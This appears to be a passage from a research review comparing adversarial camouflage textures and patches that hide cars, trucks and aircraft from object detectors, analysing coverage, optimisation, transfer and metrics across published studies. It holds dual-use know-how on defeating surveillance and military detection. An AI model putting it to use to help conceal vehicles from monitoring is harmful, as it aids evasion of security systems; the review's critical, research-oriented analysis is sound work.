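*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) provides a much cleaner comparison of areas. The researchers optimised a texture over every part of a car that an overhead camera can see, including the windows, then repeated the optimisation with a paint mask that kept the pattern off areas such as the glass. They used the same loss, renderer, car models and three target detectors (RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5) both times.

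They made this comparison six times, each time with different restrictions on the pattern. Some patterns had to consist of coarse blocks. Others could use only five colours, which the team either optimised or fixed in advance from the colours of the background.

To measure the effect, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues modified the attack success rate. A new texture can make the detector find a few cars that it missed before, so they subtract those:

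$$\text{EASR}=\frac{\text{cars lost}-\text{cars gained}}{\text{cars detected in ordinary paint}}$$

Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 ordinary cars. If a texture hides 50 of those 80 but makes the detector find 4 of the 20 it had missed, the ordinary attack success rate (ASR) is 50/80, or 62.5%, and the "effective" attack success rate (EASR) is (50 − 4)/80, or 57.5%. The table gives EASR in per cent, averaged over the three detectors. The team computed the textures with PyTorch3D, a differentiable renderer, and used Blender, a more realistic renderer, only for testing.

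| Restrictions on the pattern | PyTorch3D, glass covered | PyTorch3D, glass clear | Blender, glass covered | Blender, glass clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.77 | 75.76 | 70.02 | 44.43 |
| Coarse blocks | 94.75 | 73.39 | 63.83 | 41.49 |
| Five chosen colours | 92.63 | 71.93 | 74.65 | 52.51 |
| Five fixed colours | 37.22 | 12.58 | 55.96 | 26.43 |
| Coarse blocks, five chosen colours | 96.73 | 68.39 | 68.85 | 42.15 |
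| Coarse blocks, five fixed colours | 35.68 | 12.70 | 55.87 | 44.64 |

Leaving the glass clear weakened the attack in all twelve comparisons, by about 23 points on average in each renderer. Average precision also fell less. For the pattern with no other restrictions, it fell by 32.68% instead of 50.97% in PyTorch3D and by 40.67% instead of 63.17% in Blender.

Individual rows are less reliable than the overall pattern. With the glass clear and five fixed colours, also restricting the texture to coarse blocks raised the Blender score from 26.43% to 44.64%. A restriction can't improve the best texture available, so an 18-point difference can arise from how well one optimisation run happens to transfer to a new renderer.

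The vehicle textures in the earlier sections also leave the glass bare, and Yeghiazaryan and colleagues put FCA, DTA and ACTIVE in the same category as their masked version. Their 23-point difference therefore measures the benefit of adding the windows to a normal full-surface texture, not the benefit of going from a few panels to the whole body, which the DAS comparison tries to measure.

The glass may also matter regardless of its size, because a dark windscreen and rear window between a lighter hood, roof and boot could be one of the main cues for a car seen from above, particularly at this study's resolution of 12.5 cm per pixel. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) offers a similar explanation for tyres. Its attack on YOLOv3 was weaker at low camera angles, where the bare tyres are in view, and stronger from higher up, where often only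 painted surfaces show. This is consistent with a small uncovered part greatly weakening the effect of a large covered area, but a higher camera also changes the car's outline and how much of the roof is visible, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tyres.

In a separate test, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues left the paint unchanged and optimised shapes added to the bodywork. This gave an EASR of 89.82% in PyTorch3D and 78.86% in Blender, so these detectors depend heavily on outline, which paint cannot change.

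Two features of the study limit how far its figures apply to an ordinary detector. First, the detectors in the table were trained only on synthetic images. They reached an average precision of around 50% to 63% on real overhead photographs, whereas versions trained on real images exceeded 80%. Second, the team used these same detectors to compute the textures.

### What the extra coverage costs

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also rated how practical each design would be. They gave each one a plus, a zero or a minus for production cost, difficulty of installation and difficulty of operation, so its total can range from −3 to +3.

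| Design | Practicality score | EASR in PyTorch3D | EASR in Blender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions, glass covered | −3 | 95.77% | 70.02% |
| No restrictions, glass clear | −1 | 75.76% | 44.43% |
| Coarse blocks, glass clear | +1 | 73.39% | 41.49% |
| Coarse blocks, five fixed colours, glass clear | +3 | 12.70% | 44.64% |

FCA, DTA and ACTIVE each received −1. Leaving the windows uncovered raises the score by two points because the vehicle can then be driven, but the team estimates that a full-colour vinyl wrap would still cost at least $2,000. They consider a texture that covers the glass suitable only for a vehicle that stays parked.

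The study describes practicality and performance as inversely related, which is mostly true across the designs, but the size of the trade-off varies considerably. Restricting the pattern to coarse blocks raises practicality by two points and lowers EASR by only two or three, while fixing the colours in advance lowers EASR by about 60 points in PyTorch3D. The practicality scores are the team's own judgements, as they acknowledge, and weighting the three criteria equally suits some purposes better than others. For example, someone hiding a parked vehicle would have no reason to deduct points for driving.

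A small roof patch from earlier work also scored +3. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues judged it too small to work at their image resolution, but didn't test it alongside their own designs.

### What an unoptimised pattern does

Random patterns in the overhead study covered as much of the car as the strongest textures did. They had almost no effect in PyTorch3D, with EASRs between 0.88% and 3.86%, but reached 16.31% to 20.24% in Blender. For the texture without restrictions, covering the car therefore accounts for about 1 of 96 points in PyTorch3D and 16 of 70 in Blender, and optimisation accounts for the rest. Optimisation added little to the masked texture with five fixed colours, which scored 26.43% in Blender, against 18.95% for a random pattern in fixed colours that also covered the glass.

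The random colours and unoptimised camouflage that Suryanto and colleagues tested alongside ACTIVE are the same kind of control. The table gives AP@0.5 in per cent for cars. The FCA, DAS and ACTIVE textures all targeted YOLOv3 here.

| Texture | YOLOv3 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 90.67 | 92.20 | 87.84 | 94.30 |
| DAS (some panels) | 88.53 | 84.28 | 84.31 | 88.48 |
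| FCA (whole car) | 76.92 | 76.35 | 74.09 | 80.27 |
| Random texture (whole car) | 70.01 | 79.01 | 74.41 | 69.09 |
| Ordinary camouflage (whole car) | 60.26 | 59.48 | 58.71 | 67.21 |

FCA hid the car from YOLOv3 less well than random colours did, and much less well than ordinary camouflage. Suryanto and colleagues attribute this to reflections on the car's metallic paint, which FCA's renderer does not reproduce. The second bracket of the formula is negative for FCA on this detector, so covering the car with something unusual could account for all of FCA's 13.75-point effect and more.

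FCA lowers AP by about 9.5 points more than DAS on average in this table. The gap was 37 points in FCA's own simulator test, which used a different metric (P@0.5), but the change of metric can't fully explain such a large difference. A random texture over the full body lowers AP by 18 points on average, so covering more of the car with a busy pattern would be enough to explain the 9.5-point gap, even without any effect from its adversarial design.

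Suryanto and colleagues attribute DAS's weak results to its partial coverage. Coverage probably contributes, but it can't be the main difference between strong and weak attacks. ACTIVE and FCA both cover the whole car, with almost the same area, yet YOLOv3's AP was 19.52 under ACTIVE and 57 points higher under FCA. That gap is several times larger than any the tests above found between covering a few panels and covering the full body.

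How much a plain covering achieves also depends on the detector. In a second test by Suryanto and colleagues, on different car models, random colours lowered AP from 92.54 to 85.65 on YOLOv7 but from 83.83 to 47.77 on the transformer-based Deformable DETR. An attack that lowers Deformable DETR's AP by 30 points may therefore do no more than random colours would, so a paper needs a random-colour control for every detector it reports.

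### Small patches on large aircraft

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* that a small patch can hide a large object, so full coverage is not necessary. They pasted square patches onto aircraft in satellite and aerial pictures and optimised the patches against YOLOv2, much as Thys and colleagues had done for people. They sized each patch relative to the box around the aircraft and compared it with a patch of random noise in the same place.

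| Patch | Side, relative to the box | AP with noise | AP with optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 0.2 | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 0.1 | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 0.2 | 99.0% | 83.3% |

AP without a patch is again 100% by construction. The small patch covers 1% of the bounding box and lowered AP by 62 points. An aircraft fills only part of its box, so the patch covers more than 1% of the aircraft, but still a small share of it.

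The larger patch removed 94 points of AP, so more coverage did hide more aircraft. The formula, applied to lost AP instead of missed objects, splits each patch's effect into a part due to covering and a part due to optimisation. Quadrupling the patch area raised the loss from covering from 6.0 points to 47.7, while the loss from optimisation fell from 56.2 to 46.7.

Adhikari and colleagues take this to mean that the small pattern is more powerful. Their comparison subtracts the figures, which puts the large pattern at a disadvantage because noise had already removed nearly half of the detections, leaving fewer for the pattern to remove. An equally defensible comparison uses the proportion of remaining detections removed, which was 89% for the large pattern and 60% for the small one, and this reverses the ranking.

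Other results from the same study suggest that optimisation matters more than area. When the team shrank the large patch and put it where the small one had been, it lowered AP by 23.6 points relative to noise, less than half the effect of a patch optimised at that size. Two smaller patches with about the same combined area as the single small one hid the aircraft no better.

The most likely reason that so little coverage is enough on an aircraft is that the camera is directly overhead. The upper surface is always in view, so a patch on it appears whole in every picture and the segment-missing problem never arises. If so, extra coverage helps mainly by keeping some of the pattern visible from every side, which is consistent with the results for people turning on the spot in patterned clothing.

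The overhead view can't be the full explanation, because a later study with the same advantage found almost no effect on detectors. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) optimised flat roof decals for vehicles seen from nearly overhead. Each decal had to fit on one flat panel and use only colours that a particular printer could produce and detail that would remain visible at the camera's altitude. Compared with controls of the same size, the decals had a net effect of no more than 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points, on any detector. Most of their raw success came from having any object on the roof.

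The decals had a larger effect on segmentation models, with a net effect of 0.120 on one of them. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect in photographs of printed decals, but the test was too small to rule out an effect as large as 0.133. The aircraft patches had none of these limits on size and detail, and Adhikari and colleagues never tested printed versions. The 2020 figures alone don't establish that a small patch is enough in practice.

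A test on boats falls in between. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) reports that, when the attacker had full access to the detectors, a patch on the hull of an uncrewed vessel made two YOLO detectors miss the vessel in 6 of 33 images (18%) and 8 of 35 (23%). The percentages are very rough because there were so few images, and the study did not test a fully covered hull for comparison.

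### Larger patches are easier to find

In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) made 24 patches for buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone pictures. The patches covered between 12% and 30% of the vehicle, and most were partly transparent. His vehicle detector's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.55 on bare vehicles and 0.38 on patched ones.

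Patch size correlated strongly with the loss of detection, at 0.83, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Larger patches also tended to be more opaque, which strengthens the attack too. But the full list includes three pairs of patches that differ in size and share a loss function and opacity. The patches in each pair appear to be variants of one design, so comparing them comes close to the fair test described at the start.

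| Opacity | Share of vehicle covered | F1 for vehicles | F1 for the patch itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% → 25% | 0.43 → 0.36 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 25% → 30% | 0.33 → 0.28 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| 0.7 (grey patches) | 20% → 25% | 0.36 → 0.30 | 0.82 → 0.89 |

Each increase in area hid vehicles better. But Van Etten also trained a second detector to look for patches instead of vehicles, and it found the larger patch more easily in every pair (last column).

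Averaged over all 24 patches, the patch detector scored 0.68, which is 24% higher than the vehicle detector's 0.55 on bare vehicles. For 19 of the patches, the patch detector was more likely to find the patch than the vehicle detector was to find a bare vehicle. The patch detector had a somewhat easier task, since it had only one kind of object to find, while the vehicle detector also had to tell vans from cars and trucks.

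The patch detector almost entirely missed two black-and-white patches, scoring 0.13 and 0.12 on them, even though they covered 25% and 20% of the vehicle. One of them was the most effective of the 24 patches at hiding vehicles. Van Etten suspects that the two looked too different from the ten patches he trained the detector on. If so, adding a few patches like them to the training set might be enough for the detector to find them.

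## Do full-surface textures transfer better to other detectors and objects?

The comparison between DAS on a few panels and DAS on the whole car was already a test of transfer, because Wang and colleagues treat all four detectors in it as black-box. Full coverage added 14.9 points there. That is a gain on unfamiliar detectors, but it doesn't show that the wider texture transfers better, since a stronger attack tends to do more damage everywhere. Dividing one effect by the other separates strength from transfer:

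$$\rho=\frac{\text{average AP lost on black-box detectors}}{\text{AP lost on the white-box detector}}$$

If a texture lowers AP by 60 points on the white-box detector and by 45 on average elsewhere, *ρ* is 0.75. The ratio means little when the white-box effect is small. In ACTIVE's simulator test, DAS lowered AP by only 2.1 points on YOLOv3 and by 5.8 on average on three other detectors, which gives a *ρ* of 2.7 but doesn't show that DAS transfers well.

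An attacker may face a different detector, but may also want to put the texture on another car, a truck or a bus, or use it against a network with another task, such as labelling every pixel. A texture can work in one of these cases and fail in another, and most studies change several conditions at once.

### Other cars, trucks and buses

Suryanto and colleagues tested ACTIVE in new places on five cars that they had kept out of the optimisation, including a Jeep and a Tesla. The YOLOv3 results are the most informative about transfer between cars, because that is the detector they had attacked. ACTIVE removed 78% of YOLOv3's AP on the Audi in their main test and 74% on the new cars, where AP fell from 85.98 to 22.55.

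Repeating a tile over a car's surface, whatever its shape, seems to be enough for the attack to transfer to new cars. The DTA tile in the same tests was optimised on the Audi alone, and it removed about 63% of YOLOv3's AP both on the Audi and on the new cars. Optimising on several cars at once was meant to achieve this transfer, but it may not be the main reason for it. FCA and DAS were not in the test because each of their textures fits only one car's UV map, so the figures describe only tiled patterns and can't show how well a free texture would transfer between vehicles.

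Suryanto and colleagues also put the textures on a truck and a Volkswagen bus. In their charts, ACTIVE generally does best, which they attribute to its loss over all categories. That is a reasonable guess, but the rival methods differ from ACTIVE in other ways too. Testing it would require comparing two textures that differ only in the loss, on both the truck and the bus.

### Other detectors, and what random colours explain

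The same test on new cars included five detectors that ACTIVE had not attacked. Two of them, Deformable DETR and the detector built on PVT (Pyramid Vision Transformer), use transformers, which directly relate distant parts of an image. The table gives AP@0.5 for cars, in per cent.

| Detector | Ordinary paint | Random colours | Ordinary camouflage | UPC | DTA | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
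| YOLOv3 (attacked) | 85.98 | 66.93 | 60.73 | 83.48 | 32.24 | 22.55 |
| YOLOv7 | 92.54 | 85.65 | 69.62 | 90.00 | 59.39 | 41.55 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 83.20 | 69.59 | 55.68 | 80.58 | 45.72 | 30.38 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 82.55 | 70.43 | 64.08 | 78.36 | 43.68 | 42.00 |
| Deformable DETR | 83.83 | 47.77 | 49.91 | 73.64 | 19.43 | 14.69 |
| PVT | 88.59 | 78.42 | 67.45 | 86.61 | 56.05 | 51.54 |

ACTIVE gives the lowest AP in every row. The transformer results surprised Suryanto and colleagues most, because earlier work had found transformers harder to attack, especially with patterns computed on other kinds of network. Deformable DETR lost more AP than YOLOv3, but random colours also lowered its AP a great deal, so the losses need to be split as before.

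| Detector | AP lost under ACTIVE | Lost to random colours | Further loss under ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (attacked) | 63.43 | 19.05 | 44.38 |
| YOLOv7 | 50.99 | 6.89 | 44.10 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 52.82 | 13.61 | 39.21 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.55 | 12.12 | 28.43 |
| Deformable DETR | 69.14 | 36.06 | 33.08 |
| PVT | 37.05 | 10.17 | 26.88 |

Random colours account for just over half of the loss on Deformable DETR but less than a seventh on YOLOv7, where the further loss from ACTIVE is practically the same as on YOLOv3. The YOLOv7 result is therefore better evidence that ACTIVE exploits something its target shares with other detectors. Deformable DETR's result is due more to a general difficulty in detecting strangely painted cars.

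ACTIVE removes 69% of the AP that remains under random colours on Deformable DETR and 51% on YOLOv7, so by this relative measure the transformer is again the most affected. By either measure, the optimised pattern lowers AP much more than random colours do on all five unfamiliar detectors. Ordinary camouflage is a stronger baseline on YOLOv7, where it lowers AP by 22.92 points without any optimisation.

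ACTIVE's ratio *ρ* over the five detectors is 0.79, and DTA's is 0.77. After subtracting the effect of random colours throughout, the ratios are 0.77 and 0.74. A similar share of each texture's damage on YOLOv3 transfers to unfamiliar detectors, so ACTIVE does more damage there than DTA mainly because it does more on YOLOv3.

### Is there a fair comparison with patches?

UPC (Universal Physical Camouflage), the only patch-type attack in the first table, lowered AP by just 2 to 10 points, and on every detector it had less effect than random colours. This doesn't prove that patches don't transfer, because the comparison was not on equal terms.

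Suryanto and colleagues re-optimised rival methods such as DTA for YOLOv3 in their own simulated town. For UPC, they ran the original code, which attacks Faster R-CNN, with its original settings for cars, then applied the resulting patches as decals to the hood, doors, roof and back of each test car. UPC's patches therefore covered less of the car, but they were also tested with an unfamiliar renderer and on unfamiliar cars, scenes and detectors, so coverage is only one of the differences. Suryanto and colleagues cite this mismatch as their reason for leaving UPC out of their main comparison, although they kept it in the transfer tests.

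The choice of detector alone probably doesn't explain the poor result. Dynamic R-CNN is a close relative of Faster R-CNN, yet UPC reduced its performance by only 2.62 points. A bigger cause may be the new rendering, or that the patches were too small or out of view. A matched test would optimise the patches on YOLOv3 in the same simulator and put them on the same cars.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared DAS and FCA textures on more equal terms in *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*. They computed both textures for the same Audi with the same training settings, and tested them in CARLA at 40 angles and 15 distances.

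| Texture | AP lost on YOLOv3 | AP lost on YOLOv6 | AP lost on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS (some panels) | 7.98 | 7.74 | 6.32 |
| FCA (whole car) | 8.57 | 4.95 | 9.60 |

The averages are 7.3 and 7.7 points, so the full-surface texture had almost no advantage, and on YOLOv6 the partial one did better. However, Jiang and colleagues went through the training images only once, with a step size a thousandth of the learning rate in the original FCA. Both textures were probably far from fully trained, so we can't learn much about coverage by comparing them. The paper also doesn't identify the detector used to compute the textures, so it isn't clear which column measures transfer.

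That leaves the two versions of DAS as the best evidence that coverage helps on unfamiliar detectors, but the comparison is flawed because a different team produced each version. Neither study gives a reliable *ρ* for both partial and full coverage. Wider coverage may well improve the result on a new detector simply by strengthening the attack.

### Forty-eight detectors

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) is a much broader test, with 23 attacks and 48 detectors. It uses CARLA to render every vehicle and clothing attack under the same conditions: 3 objects, 10 kinds of weather, 2 camera heights, 8 directions, 5 distances and 3 places, for a total of 7,200 images per attack. This removes a common source of unfairness, where one team's texture gets better light or an easier angle than another's.

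Their ASR is the relative fall in average recall. If a detector's recall drops from 80% on clean images to 24% under attack, the ASR is 70%. False alarms don't affect recall, so this measure more closely reflects whether the detector finds the object.

ACTIVE's attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 70% on some detectors, while some other vehicle attacks stayed below 20%. Most vehicle attacks performed poorly against the strongest detectors, which Lian and colleagues say include EfficientNet, RTMDet and the YOLO series. They suggest that attacks lag behind detectors, since many of the textures targeted older models. However, detectors with high accuracy on clean images were not always resistant. The ASR includes any effect that an unoptimised covering would also have.

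The benchmark groups attacks by target object, not by coverage, so it is a poor guide to patches. Of the seven vehicle attacks it lists, FCA, DTA, ACTIVE and CAMOU cover the bodywork. POOPatch is a patch, but it was designed to fool depth estimation, in which a network judges how far away each pixel is. The 3D attack 3D2Fool also targeted depth estimation. Lian and colleagues included such attacks to see whether they transfer. A poor result for POOPatch could therefore come from the change of task or the difference in coverage, so it wouldn't show that vehicle patches in general do badly.

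Attacks on people did much worse than attacks on vehicles. Most had an attack success rate (ASR) below 20%, and they reduced detectors' average recall by less than 20%, compared with up to 50% for vehicles. Lian and colleagues suggest that the stronger vehicle attacks take 3D space into account during optimisation, whereas most person attacks optimise a flat patch.

Hu and colleagues' test of worn clothing gives this explanation some independent support, since simulating folds greatly improved the attack at equal coverage. But the benchmark's results fit the explanation less well. Its most effective person attack was AdvTexture, which uses no 3D model of the wearer. If 3D optimisation were the deciding factor, AdvCaT, which Hu and colleagues optimised on 3D meshes, should have beaten it.

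AdvTexture's lead may come partly from the metric if the benchmark uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, which is what the "50" in the metric's name usually means. AdvTexture looks far stronger at that threshold than at lower ones. An unfamiliar body model may have weakened AdvCaT's results, as it seems to have done in other teams' tests.

The setup of the comparison between cars and people also favours the attacks on cars. The FCA, DTA and ACTIVE teams computed their textures on images from CARLA, the simulator the benchmark uses, while the patch by Thys and colleagues, like several other person attacks, came from photographs. The vehicle attacks also cover more of their target on the whole, and people are flexible and very common in detectors' training data. Any of these differences could produce a gap. To isolate the effect of 3D optimisation, Lian and colleagues would need to compare two attacks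 on the same object, with the same coverage and training images.

### Retraining on failures

Wang and colleagues tried to improve FCA's transfer by further optimising the texture on the training images in which the car was still detected. They did this separately for YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, SSD and Mask R-CNN. The table gives the resulting ASR in per cent.

| Source of the difficult images | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
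|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 87.67 | 72.11 | 78.42 | 75.16 |
| YOLOv5 | 90.10 | 71.35 | 79.17 | 73.99 |
| Faster R-CNN | 88.92 | 70.80 | 79.65 | 74.06 |
| SSD | 86.97 | 70.04 | 78.06 | 73.17 |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.80 | 70.44 | 79.43 | 74.13 |

The largest gain was 2.43 points, and every retrained texture did slightly worse on both R-CNN detectors. Even the images that came from Faster R-CNN didn't help against it. All these changes are smaller than the five or six points that different starting colours could produce, so they may be noise.

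This is probably because every correction to the texture still came from YOLOv3's gradients. An image can be difficult because Faster R-CNN finds the car in it, even though YOLOv3 already misses the car. YOLOv3's loss on that image is then low, so the optimiser has little to correct. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation. Using another detector to choose the images doesn't provide the gradients needed to fool that detector.

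The failures overlapped across detectors, though. The attack's failure rates against the four detectors add up to about 92%, but the difficult images make up only 41% of the training set. So on average, the attack failed against just over two of the four detectors on each difficult image. It failed against all four on almost no images.

### A texture for trucks

Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2025), in *TACO*, optimised a texture for a military truck against YOLOv8. The texture covers the body and tarpaulin, about 80% of the visible surface, but not parts such as the wheels and bumper. They tested it in locations not used in the optimisation, and counted a truck labelled "car" as detected rather than as a successful attack. The first five rows give AP@0.5 in per cent, and the last gives the share of images in which the detector still found the truck.

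| Texture | YOLOv8 (attacked) | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 72.95 | 72.16 | 61.32 | 83.77 | 63.61 | 64.41 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 80.57 | 73.05 | 65.18 | 77.70 | 63.17 | 66.19 |
| Random colours | 67.05 | 72.14 | 55.37 | 82.02 | 59.48 | 64.70 |
| DTA | 28.65 | 36.63 | 30.68 | 45.32 | 36.33 | 41.21 |
| TACO | 0.99 | 4.91 | 13.81 | 31.57 | 24.10 | 26.00 |
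| TACO, share of images with truck found | 0.97 | 4.48 | 13.54 | 35.58 | 55.11 | 32.47 |

Random colours had almost no effect here, and camouflage made the truck easier for YOLOv8 to find, perhaps because military trucks are often camouflaged. TACO's effect must therefore come almost entirely from optimisation. It was strongest on other YOLO versions, which in this test also share YOLOv8's type of output layer, and weaker on the remaining three detectors. The ratio *ρ* is 0.68 for TACO and 0.70 for DTA. As in the tests on cars, the better attack is stronger on every detector, but roughly the same share of each attack's effect transfers.

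The choice of metric can matter a great deal. TACO cut FCOS's AP by more than 60%, but FCOS still found the truck in 55% of images, down from 75% with ordinary paint. AP also falls when false boxes rank above correct ones, which may explain the larger drop in AP.

Dimitriu and colleagues also changed the loss while keeping the coverage constant. Their class loss lowers the score of every category in each box that lies mostly on the truck. To select these boxes they use

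$$\text{IoP}=\frac{\text{area shared by predicted and true box}}{\text{area of predicted box}}$$

A small box in the middle of the truck might have an IoU of only 0.1, but its IoP is 1. A filter based on IoU ignores such boxes, and with the resulting textures, the detector reported objects such as apples and suitcases on the side of the truck. These false detections disappeared with the IoP filter in the examples shown.

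A second loss term lowers the overlap between predicted boxes and the true one. Adding it to the class loss reduced AP on YOLOv8, the white-box detector, by less than a point, from 2.83 to 1.89. At equal coverage, it reduced AP on unfamiliar detectors by 11 to 18 points: from 44.00 to 25.86 on FCOS, from 42.80 to 31.05 on DETR, and from 48.84 to 37.86 on Faster R-CNN. Judged on YOLOv8 alone, the term would have seemed barely worth including, because AP there was already close to zero and had little room to fall.

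### Optimising against several detectors

A more direct remedy is to attack several detectors at once. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, introduced such a method under the name JMOF. (They describe TACO as a multi-model attack too, but its designers computed it on YOLOv8 alone.)

JMOF first chooses the detectors. For each pair, the software computes the gradients *g_a* and *g_b* that each detector would use to correct the texture, and measures how far they agree:

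$$S(a,b)=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

The result is 1 if both detectors require the same change of colours and −1 if they require opposite changes. The selection starts with the least similar pair, then repeatedly adds the candidate that is least similar to its closest match among the detectors already chosen. Liu and colleagues chose YOLOv3, ViTDet and two detectors built on the networks ConvNeXt and Swin-T.

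Using dissimilar detectors should cover more weaknesses, but their gradients can cancel out. JMOF therefore divides the texture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and adjusts the detectors' gradients in each square to be at right angles and equally long. If two equally long gradients point 120 degrees apart, their sum is only as long as one of them. If they are at right angles, the sum is 1.41 times as long as one. Equal lengths also keep a detector with large gradients from dominating the sum. JMOF then gives more weight to whichever detector is currently hardest to fool.

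One part of the loss lowers the detectors' scores. Another part, the *feature loss*, weakens and evens out the detectors' internal responses to the car, on the theory that these responses are more alike across detectors than the final outputs are. Training also blanks out random blocks of the texture so that the attack can't depend on a few spots.

The table shows the results when each component is removed. ASR here is the share of images in which the detector's confidence falls below 50%. The last row is for a version that still uses the alignment but applies it to the whole texture at once.

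| Version | Four attacked detectors | Other convolutional detectors | Other transformer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.81% | 82.08% | 79.99% |
| Without detection loss | 40.71% | 41.68% | 46.95% |
| Without feature loss | 57.91% | 68.75% | 64.93% |
| Without smoothness | 63.67% | 67.90% | 66.45% |
| Without random blanking | 69.97% | 75.85% | 73.42% |
| Alignment over whole texture | 62.90% | 70.95% | 73.72% |

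The attack appears to do better on the unfamiliar detectors than on the four it targeted. This is probably because the two groups differ in how hard they are to fool, as the selection favours unusual detectors. The feature loss strengthens the attack in general. Removing it weakened the attack by 19 points on the targeted detectors, 13 on unfamiliar convolutional detectors and 15 on unfamiliar transformers. Liu and colleagues take the last two drops as evidence that the loss aids transfer, but these figures don't show that it helps against unfamiliar detectors in particular.

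Experiments that vary the detectors used to compute a texture give better evidence about transfer. A texture computed on two similar detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, did far worse on detectors not used to compute it than textures computed on dissimilar pairs. Results improved as the number of detectors rose from two to four, but adding a fifth, RTMDet, helped very little. A texture computed on a Swin-T detector alone worked better against convolutional detectors than one computed on YOLOv3 alone, even though YOLOv3 is convolutional. Liu and colleagues found that Swin-T's gradients were more similar to those of the other detectors. FCA and ACTIVE both used YOLOv3, which may explain some of their losses in transfer.

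Liu and colleagues also found that most earlier textures worked well from the front, the rear and above, but less well from the side at low camera angles. They infer that ordinary optimisation concentrates the attack on the compact front and rear and neglects the large side panels, but they measured success by viewing angle, not by which part of the car produced the effect. They also point out that a side view exposes more unpainted surface, which could be enough to produce the same result. Random blanking raised the ASR by six or seven points overall, but that average doesn't show whether the sides gained most.

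The original FCA test shows no such weakness. At the three middle distances, FCA's average ASR on YOLOv5 was 2 to 11 points higher from the sides than from the ends, assuming the test measured angles from the front or rear of the car. The test used one detector and a plain background, so it doesn't refute the newer finding, but the weakness evidently doesn't appear in every test.

Liu and colleagues tested the texture on other vehicles by moving it from an SUV to a sports car and a minibus. They made a new UV map for each vehicle but did not optimise the texture further. A free texture can therefore transfer to other vehicles with this extra step. They show the successes only as pictures and report no success rate to compare with ACTIVE's.

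The evidence is weaker for newer detectors. The four that Liu and colleagues attacked date from 2022 or earlier, and the newest in PADetBench, such as YOLOv8 and DDQ, date from 2023. PADetBench also includes no open-vocabulary detectors, which detect whatever a text prompt describes. TACO's loss lowers the scores of 80 fixed categories, and open-vocabulary detectors have no such list, so good transfer to YOLO versions is weak evidence of how well the texture would work on them.

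### Segmentation and depth

Suryanto and colleagues also tested ACTIVE's texture, without further optimisation, on three segmentation networks, which label pixels rather than draw boxes. The table gives the percentage of the car's pixels that each network labelled "car". Cityscapes and COCO are the image collections used to train the networks.

| Texture | MaX-DeepLab, Cityscapes | Axial-DeepLab, Cityscapes | MaX-DeepLab, COCO |
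|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 90.70 | 92.76 | 89.77 |
| Random colours | 78.20 | 88.24 | 81.68 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 50.23 | 74.78 | 64.11 |
| UPC | 74.70 | 83.66 | 75.85 |
| DTA | 31.53 | 55.68 | 32.85 |
| ACTIVE | 17.45 | 32.04 | 23.46 |

ACTIVE lowered the figure by 61 to 73 points, while random colours lowered it by only 5 to 13. Ordinary camouflage had a much larger effect than random colours, lowering the figure by 40 points on the first network, compared with 73 for ACTIVE. UPC beat random colours on all three networks after losing to them on all six detectors, which is another reason not to dismiss patches based on the detector results. Pixels that a network labelled "truck" would count as lost, although in some of the pictures the car does merge into the road or go unlabelled.

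Liu and colleagues found that their textures transferred less well to segmentation. They computed one texture using two detectors, and another using a detector together with the segmentation network K-Net. They measured segmentation by IoU, which here is the overlap between the pixels labelled as the car and the car's true outline.

| Texture computed on | AP, Swin-T | AP, Cascade R-CNN | IoU, K-Net | IoU, SAN | IoU, MaskFormer |
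|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 93.78 | 89.77 | 83.80 | 84.41 | 85.14 |
| Swin-T and YOLOv3 | 41.49 | 21.84 | 71.39 | 80.44 | 54.66 |
| Swin-T and K-Net, plain sum | 57.12 | 41.22 | 59.35 | 77.63 | 36.57 |
| Swin-T and K-Net, aligned | 46.59 | 28.84 | 37.91 | 63.20 | 27.05 |

Only the second row tests transfer from detection to segmentation, because the last two textures were optimised using K-Net's gradients. In that row, the drop was 30 points on MaskFormer, 12 on K-Net and only 4 on SAN. Replacing YOLOv3 with K-Net and aligning the gradients lowered all three scores much further, but weakened the attack on the detectors shown by 5 to 7 points. Part of that gain does transfer, since SAN and MaskFormer were not used in the optimisation.

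The texture computed on two detectors changed the car's estimated depth by 7.92, in units the paper doesn't specify. A texture computed jointly on Swin-T and the depth network DPT changed it by 56.68 and was still nearly as effective against Swin-T, with an AP of 46.13. Evidently, a pattern that hides a car from detectors may not change its estimated depth much unless the attacker also optimises for that.

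## How much of the effect survives in realistic simulation and outdoors?

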